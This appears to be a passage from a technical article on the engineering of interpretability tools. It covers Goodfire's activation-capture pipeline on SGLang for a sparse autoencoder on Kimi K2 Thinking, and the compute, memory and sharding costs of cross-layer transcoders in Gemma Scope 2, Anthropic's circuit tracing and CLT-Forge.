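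Training the SAE would still work without this information, because the loss is computed separately for each activation. But interpreting a latent means looking at the text on which it activates, so Goodfire recorded the source of every activation. For each pass, the program saves which sequences are present, where each begins in the list and how far into the original prompt its chunk starts. It later uses these numbers to split the list into sequences and compute each token's position. Some of SGLang's internal fields mean different things in prefill and decode, so the code must also track the phase.

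The eight GPUs also split the language model by tensor parallelism, the same method as the tensor sharding of an SAE, so each computes only part of a layer's output. A program that saved activations at an arbitrary point might get eight partial vectors, which it would have to collect and combine.

Goodfire avoided this by saving the residual stream just after the model adds the MLP block's output. By then the GPUs have summed their partial results, because the next layer needs the complete vector. All eight GPUs hold the same complete activation, so saving one copy is enough. This works for an SAE on the residual stream, but anyone who wanted the individual neurons inside an MLP would still have to gather them from several GPUs.

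### Moving activations without stopping the model

If the language model had to wait while each activation travelled to the CPU and onto a disk, it would lose much of its speed. The three stages also run at different and varying speeds. Goodfire therefore separated them with buffers:

1. **On the GPU**, the program copies each activation into a staging buffer that it has reserved in advance. The model can then continue and reuse the original memory. The program also adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory, which states where the copy is, which tokens it belongs to and how to tell when the copying has finished.
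2. **From GPU to CPU**, a separate thread takes the next record, waits until the copy is complete and transfers it to pinned memory. This is memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly while other work continues.
3. **From CPU to disk**, another thread separates the activations into sequences, labels them, compresses them and writes them in large batches.

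The first copy takes almost no time. Each Kimi K2 activation vector has 7,168 16-bit entries and takes up 14 KB. At Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens per second, a group of eight GPUs produces 200 MB of activations per second. An H100 can read and write that much in about 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.01 percent of each second.

The transfer to the CPU isn't demanding either, since the connection between a GPU and its host typically carries tens of gigabytes per second. But Goodfire had to avoid making the model wait for each transfer to finish. Buffers can absorb a temporary slowdown. With 10 GB of buffer space, for example, the model could run for 50 seconds while the disk was blocked. If the disk were always slower than the model, though, the buffers would eventually fill and the model would have to wait.

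### Checking the figures

Goodfire reports that a node of eight GPUs processes 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, ten nodes process 140,000 tokens per second and need 5.95 hours for 3 billion tokens, which matches the six hours Goodfire reports. A single node would need two and a half days.

| Quantity | Reported | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Time on ten nodes | 6 hours | 5.95 hours |
| Storage, compressed | about 33 TB | 43 TB before compression |
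| Storage per token | | 11 KB compressed, 14.3 KB uncompressed |
| Writing speed, all nodes | | 1.5 GB per second |
| Time at 100 tokens per second | over a year | 347 days |

The storage figure implies that compression shrank the data by about 23 percent. This is plausible for lossless compression of 16-bit numbers, whose exponents tend to repeat. Eight-bit numbers would have taken only 21.5 TB without compression, so Goodfire must have kept more precision than that.

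Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. By that estimate, its method was up to 28 times as fast. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so at two operations per parameter, one node performed 9 × 10^14 operations per second. If the GPUs were H100s, they ran at about 11 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so there may be room for further gains.

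Saving one layer keeps storage moderate, because the residual stream of all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take about 2 PB at the same compression. The saved activations are in text order, one record per sequence, so they need shuffling before being used to train an SAE, a step Goodfire does not describe.

Three billion tokens is little training data for an SAE on a model this large. DeepMind used 4 billion for its narrowest SAEs on Gemma 2, and OpenAI found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Goodfire calls its run an initial pass. Other work on activations has used less data. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion residual stream activations to learn their distribution.

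### How good the resulting SAE is

Goodfire published no measure of the SAE's quality. Its account omits the number of latents, how many are active per token, how many are dead, and how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations. The account therefore shows that the pipeline can deliver activations quickly, but not that 3 billion are enough to train a good SAE on a trillion-parameter model.

The evidence for the SAE consists of demonstrations. Goodfire strengthened or weakened latents while Kimi K2 Thinking was reasoning, and the reasoning changed. In a live demonstration for Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, the company steered the model with a latent for Gen Z slang. Language models had written the latents' labels. These examples show that some latents influence the model in recognisable ways, but an SAE could have a few such latents and still miss most of what the activations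 contain.

Steering reused much of the same infrastructure, because a server that can read the residual stream at a given point can also be modified to change it there. This reuse is a practical reason to build on an inference server even when a slower program could collect the data.

Goodfire had already trained two SAEs on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one on a reasoning dataset that Goodfire had built and the other on a large public set of math problems. When it released the SAEs, Goodfire explained that it had used a custom inference engine for this work. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it could leave most of the work of running the model to SGLang's developers and maintain only its own additions.

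Similar tools now exist for other purposes. vLLM documents a program that collects a language model's activations to train speculators, small models that guess the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once. The program sends many requests to a vLLM server in parallel and saves the activations to disk. It can also check that every saved file matches the expected tokens and sequence length, which would catch the kind of mix-up that Goodfire's metadata is meant to prevent. The server only has to be configured to return its activations, so a team training an SAE may no longer need to modify an inference server.

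## Gemma Scope 2 and cross-layer transcoders

Goodfire needed activations from only one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. A dictionary that spans many layers needs activations from all of them for every token, and its size can grow with the square of the number of layers. Anthropic trained such dictionaries for a study it published in March 2025, and Google DeepMind included some in Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

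### Why dictionaries span layers

A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of an MLP from its input. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from several layers with one shared set of latents. In DeepMind's crosscoders, each latent takes its value from one layer and contributes to the reconstruction at that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to MLPs. If x^ℓ is the residual stream that enters the MLP of layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of that MLP, then

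$$z^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and usually includes a sparsity penalty.

Researchers use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show how active latents influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as ten nodes. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, a CLT can represent it as one latent that affects many layers. McDougall and colleagues compared graphs from both methods on Gemma 3 1B and found, as Anthropic had, that the CLT graphs were smaller.

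The smaller graph can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which a CLT replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The CLT's output was correct, but its graph did not show the path the model actually used. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, presumably because one early latent that contributes directly to a late layer adds less to the penalty than a chain of latents.

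### A cost that grows with the square of the depth

In a model with L layers, the latents of the first layer need L decoder blocks, those of the second need L − 1, and those of the last need one. The total is L(L + 1)/2, or 351 blocks for 26 layers.

Suppose each layer has F latents, so each encoder and each decoder block has F × d parameters. Training takes two dense products for each encoder (the forward pass and the weight gradient) and three for each decoder block. Each product takes 2Fd operations per token, so

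$$\text{parameters} = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}\,Fd, \qquad \text{operations per token} = L(3L+7)\,Fd$$

With one layer, these formulas give the 2nd parameters and 10nd operations of an SAE without the offset b_pre. The table gives both quantities in units of Fd. The last two columns show what would remain if only the encoders' forward products stayed dense, and how much that would save:

| Layers | Decoder blocks | Parameters | Dense operations | Encoder forward only | Largest saving |
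|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5× |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 76 | 8 | 10× |
| 16 | 136 | 152 | 880 | 32 | 28× |
| 26 | 351 | 377 | 2,210 | 52 | 43× |

The growth is quadratic when the number of latents per layer is fixed. If the total number of latents n is fixed instead, each latent has (L + 1)/2 decoder vectors on average, so parameters and operations grow only linearly with depth.

This distinction matters for Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and activations of length 1,152. McDougall and colleagues list its CLTs with 256K and 512K latents, without specifying whether these are totals or numbers per layer:

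| | 524,288 latents in total | 524,288 latents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | about 20,000 | 524,288 |
| Encoder parameters | 0.6 billion | 15.7 billion |
| Decoder parameters | 8.2 billion | 212 billion |
| Parameters, gradients and second moments at 32 bits | 105 GB | 2.7 TB |

The 512K figure is probably the total number of latents across all layers. DeepMind built its CLTs from the latents of single-layer models, and the widest transcoders it lists for Gemma 3 1B have 256K latents, too few to supply 512K per layer. Even with 512K latents in total, the CLT has 8.8 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as Gemma 3 1B.

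According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release covers five sizes of Gemma 3 but includes CLTs only for the two smallest (270 million and 1 billion parameters). For every size, it includes crosscoders that each cover four layers and need only 10 decoder blocks. On Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and d = 5,376, the widest crosscoder has about 1 million latents and 20 billion parameters, while a CLT with the same number of latents would have about 183 billion parameters. DeepMind doesn't say why it stopped at 1B, but the number of parameters in larger CLTs is a likely reason.

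The activation data per token grows in proportion to the number of layers, L. For Gemma 3 1B, the inputs and outputs of all 26 MLPs take 240 KB per token at 32 bits per value, or about 1 GB for a batch of 4,096 tokens. Each training example must combine activations from the same token across all layers, so every layer's activations must be shuffled in the same order.

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team reports 110 petabytes of data for the whole release. The CLTs probably added little to this, because the single-layer models already required activations from every layer. One token's activations from all layers of the five models, at the three SAE sites and the MLP inputs, take about 10 MB at 32-bit precision, so 110 petabytes would hold the activations for about 11 billion tokens.

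### More traffic for the same arithmetic

Anthropic's CLTs are larger than DeepMind's. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents across all layers on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They divided the latents among accelerators, as in the tensor sharding of an SAE, so an all-reduce had to sum the predictions for every layer.

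Anthropic fills a fixed share of each accelerator's memory with parameters, so an accelerator does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether it holds part of a CLT or part of a single-layer transcoder. But the CLT's predictions cover L layers, so the all-reduce moves L times as much data. Ameisen and colleagues advise anyone training CLTs to spend more time optimising network operations.

The following estimates for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and d = 2,304, assume as before that each accelerator holds a billion parameters, computes at an H100's peak speed and sends 50 GB per second. The dense arithmetic takes about 6 microseconds per token. The all-reduce takes 0.2 microseconds for a single-layer transcoder and 4.8 for a CLT, almost as long as the arithmetic. If sparse kernels reduced the arithmetic to the encoder's forward product, it would take only 0.14 microseconds, and accelerators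 training a CLT would spend nearly all their time waiting for the network.

Data parallelism would require more communication than tensor sharding because the devices would have to sum gradients instead of predictions. McDougall and colleagues also split the decoders over many devices and kept data parallelism to a minimum to avoid summing gradients. For the CLT with 512K latents and a batch of 4,096, the predictions take 0.49 GB at 32 bits and the gradients take 35 GB, or 71 times as much. For an SAE with the same number of latents and the same batch, the ratio is 256. Tensor sharding has a smaller advantage for CLTs because their predictions also grow with the number of layers.

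Ameisen and colleagues propose, but did not implement, a way to remove the all-reduce. The encoder would stay divided by latent, but each device would hold a slice of the output dimensions for all the decoders. Each device could then compute the error for its own slice without partial sums from other devices. It would need the values of all active latents, but with 200 active latents at 8 bytes each, it would receive only 1.6 KB per token, compared with the 240 KB it sends in the all-reduce for Gemma 2 2B. The backward pass would need a second exchange.

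### Sparse kernels when the number of active latents varies

OpenAI's sparse kernels save at most a factor of five or six on an SAE, but they could save much more on a CLT, because most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. Anthropic did not use these kernels, but DeepMind adapted them. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of operations then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square. This matches the column for the encoder's forward product in the table above.

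The kernels require the number of active latents to be known in advance, but JumpReLU does not fix that number. McDougall and colleagues write that they did not find it beneficial to extend the kernels to JumpReLU at their scale, and that they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK, another activation rule, and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. But Google DeepMind states in its announcement that all released models are JumpReLU models trained with a penalty on deviations from a target L0. These two DeepMind accounts cannot both describe the whole training of the released CLTs, unless "typically" allows for an exception.

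BatchTopK is the only method DeepMind explains in detail. It keeps the kB largest latents in a batch of B tokens, so one token may have 50 active latents and another 300, but the total is always the same. This fixed total suits JAX, the framework DeepMind used, which compiles programs for arrays of fixed size. The selection produces a list of positions and values, which the kernel decodes in the same way as OpenAI's kernel.

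After training, each latent gets a fixed threshold that makes it activate about as often as it did during training. The model can then process a token without comparing it with the rest of the batch.

DeepMind also avoided the all-gather that OpenAI needed to find the largest latents across devices. With S devices and a batch of B tokens, each device selects kB/S latents from its own part of the dictionary. For k = 150, B = 4,096 and S = 16, each device makes 38,400 selections, so random variation between tokens mostly averages out. A lasting imbalance could still occur if one device holds many frequent latents. Ordinary TopK would suit this scheme poorly because, with L layers, DeepMind's formula gives each device k/(LS) latents per token in each layer, or 0.36 for the same k and S with 26 layers.

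Each device holds some latents from every layer. If each held a few whole layers instead, the equal quotas would force all groups of layers to be equally active, but McDougall and colleagues found that the number of active latents rises through the network and drops near the end. Under their scheme, latents on different devices never compete. Sharing the selected latents with every device would restore that competition but require S times as many memory lookups.

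DeepMind selected the largest values approximately, using a routine that returns, on average, at least a chosen share of them. Settings between 75 and 97.5 percent worked well.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, uses JumpReLU and sparse decoding together. It starts with dense products, measures L0 on each batch and switches to a sparse routine once L0 is low enough. The routine is PyTorch's standard embedding_bag function, which accepts lists of different lengths for different tokens.

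Sparse decoding was as fast as dense decoding at about 20, 50 and 100 active latents for dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation, respectively. It is therefore faster only when fewer than roughly one latent in 650 to 800 is active, a stricter condition than the one in 300 that memory bandwidth alone would suggest. In the largest run, L0 fell below 100 after a third of the training, so sparse decoding gave no benefit before then. The timings cover only decoding, not the whole training step.

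JumpReLU also limits what the backward pass can skip. Ameisen and colleagues note that its substitute gradient is nonzero for inactive latents just below their thresholds. A kernel that skipped these latents would change the training rule. They think it plausible that the change would not matter, but they did not test it. A kernel could instead include these latents in its list, which would make the list somewhat longer.

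To reduce dead latents, the CLT-Forge loss includes a term that gives a gradient to every latent whose pre-activation is below a certain value. On most tokens, that is nearly the whole dictionary, so the encoder's weight gradient has to stay dense. For 26 layers, this would halve the largest possible saving, from 43 to 21.

### Starting from trained single-layer models

McDougall and colleagues found that multi-layer models took much more compute to train than single-layer ones, even with sparse kernels. They therefore initialized CLTs and crosscoders from single-layer models they had already trained.

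DeepMind had trained those models with a Matryoshka loss, which trains the first latents of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest. The most useful latents therefore tend to come first, so DeepMind built a multi-layer dictionary by taking the first few thousand from each layer. The result contained many duplicates, because a common concept appears among the first latents of every layer's dictionary and the combined dictionary could represent it up to 26 times.

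The solution was to choose latents layer by layer:

1. Start with the earliest layer and take latents from the beginning of its dictionary.
2. For each chosen latent, compute the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vectors of later layers.
3. In each later layer, mark the latent with the largest dot product as a duplicate.
4. Move to the next layer and take latents from the beginning of its dictionary, skipping the marked ones.

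The dot product is a sensible measure of similarity here because the residual stream carries an early latent's output to later layers, where its dot product with a later latent's encoder vector indicates how strongly it would activate that latent. However, the procedure as described marks the closest latent even if the match is poor, so it may also exclude some latents that are not duplicates. DeepMind does not explain how it set the decoder blocks for later layers, which have no counterpart in a single-layer transcoder.

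The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents. If the latents taken from each of 26 transcoders had an L0 of 100, the CLT would start with 2,600 active latents per token, while DeepMind aimed for 50 or 150. Lowering L0 suddenly could make training unstable, so DeepMind set the initial target to the sum of the single-layer L0 values and lowered it gradually over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens at its batch size.

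To check the method, McDougall and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between a crosscoder's decoder vectors and their initial values. The similarity fell during training but stayed fairly high, which they take as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of those needed in the multi-layer model.

The evidence is limited because latents can also stay near their starting point if training is short or if the starting point is a local optimum. A comparison with a randomly initialised crosscoder at equal compute would test this, but DeepMind did not publish one. The measurement also comes from a crosscoder on a few layers, whereas a CLT's latents have to predict outputs in up to 26 layers. DeepMind reports that the method shortened training but does not say by how much.

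### What published CLT runs cost

Anthropic gave compute estimates for CLTs on two open models, and Draye and colleagues reported an actual run:

| CLT | Latents in total | Training tokens | Tokens per latent | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 18-layer model | 10 million | 3 billion | 300 | not published |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 16 billion | 530 | not published |
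| Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 500 | 210 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 600 | 3,844 |
| CLT-Forge, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 0.3 billion | 290 | 141 |

Anthropic's estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed. The formula for dense products gives operation counts within 4 percent of Anthropic's for both models, so the estimates evidently don't include any savings from sparse kernels.

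All these runs used few tokens for the size of their dictionaries. OpenAI's largest SAE had about 2,400 training tokens per latent, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents had 61,000. A CLT latent takes more compute per token than an SAE latent (8.5 times as much for 26 layers, with dense products), so the same amount of compute covers fewer tokens. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents, which they call a rough guess from earlier experiments. This is in line with what OpenAI found for SAEs.

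Anthropic discusses the effect of shuffling more directly for its CLT runs than for its SAE runs. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled activations token by token and found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. They suspect that a partial shuffle could work as well as a full one, but give no figures for either claim.

The CLT-Forge run trained 65,536 latents in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers and took 17.6 hours on eight H100s. By the formula above, this CLT has 20.4 billion parameters. Draye and colleagues mention 27.4 billion, but that figure is for a wider dictionary than the one they trained, and their formula omits 16 of the 152 weight matrices. At half of peak speed, the run would have taken about 20 H100-hours even if every matrix product were dense. It took seven times as long, so the library could be made considerably faster.

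Storing the activations of every layer takes a lot of space, even for a short run. Draye and colleagues reduced theirs from about 20 TB to 4 TB by using 8-bit numbers and compression, although the 8-bit format introduced a 12.5 percent reconstruction error. They did not publish a comparison of CLTs trained on compressed and uncompressed activations.

Among other open libraries, EleutherAI's version of sparsify for CLTs generates activations during training and uses TopK, which gives its kernels a fixed number of active latents to process. *decode clt* divides the latents across GPUs and can stream stored activations from a server to the training machines. Some smaller libraries support only data parallelism, which is enough for models the size of GPT-2.

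### Whether every latent needs a decoder for every later layer

The extra decoders are worthwhile only if they improve results more than using the same compute to train more single-layer latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. A CLT needs fewer latents to reach a given level of performance, which offsets the extra compute each one takes. When the largest CLT for the 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the next token matched the original model's in only about half of the test cases. Google DeepMind recommends its single-layer transcoders for circuit analysis, and most sizes of Gemma 3 have no CLT.

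Many of the decoder blocks may contribute little. In CLTs trained on vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that most contributions to a layer came from nearby layers, although those to a special token that summarises the image came from a wider range. If the same held for language models, an engineer could let each latent contribute only to its own layer and the next five. A 26-layer model would then need 141 decoder blocks instead of 351.

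Sharing decoder weights across layers could save more, and decode clt has an option for this, called tied decoders. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which each latent has one decoder vector and a learned matrix for each pair of layers, shared by all latents, transforms that vector. Gemma 3 1B would need 325 of these matrices, with 0.43 billion parameters in total. A CLT with 512K latents would shrink from 8.8 billion parameters to 1.6 billion, compared with 1.2 billion for separate transcoders with the same total number of latents. Anthropic has not reported a test of this design.
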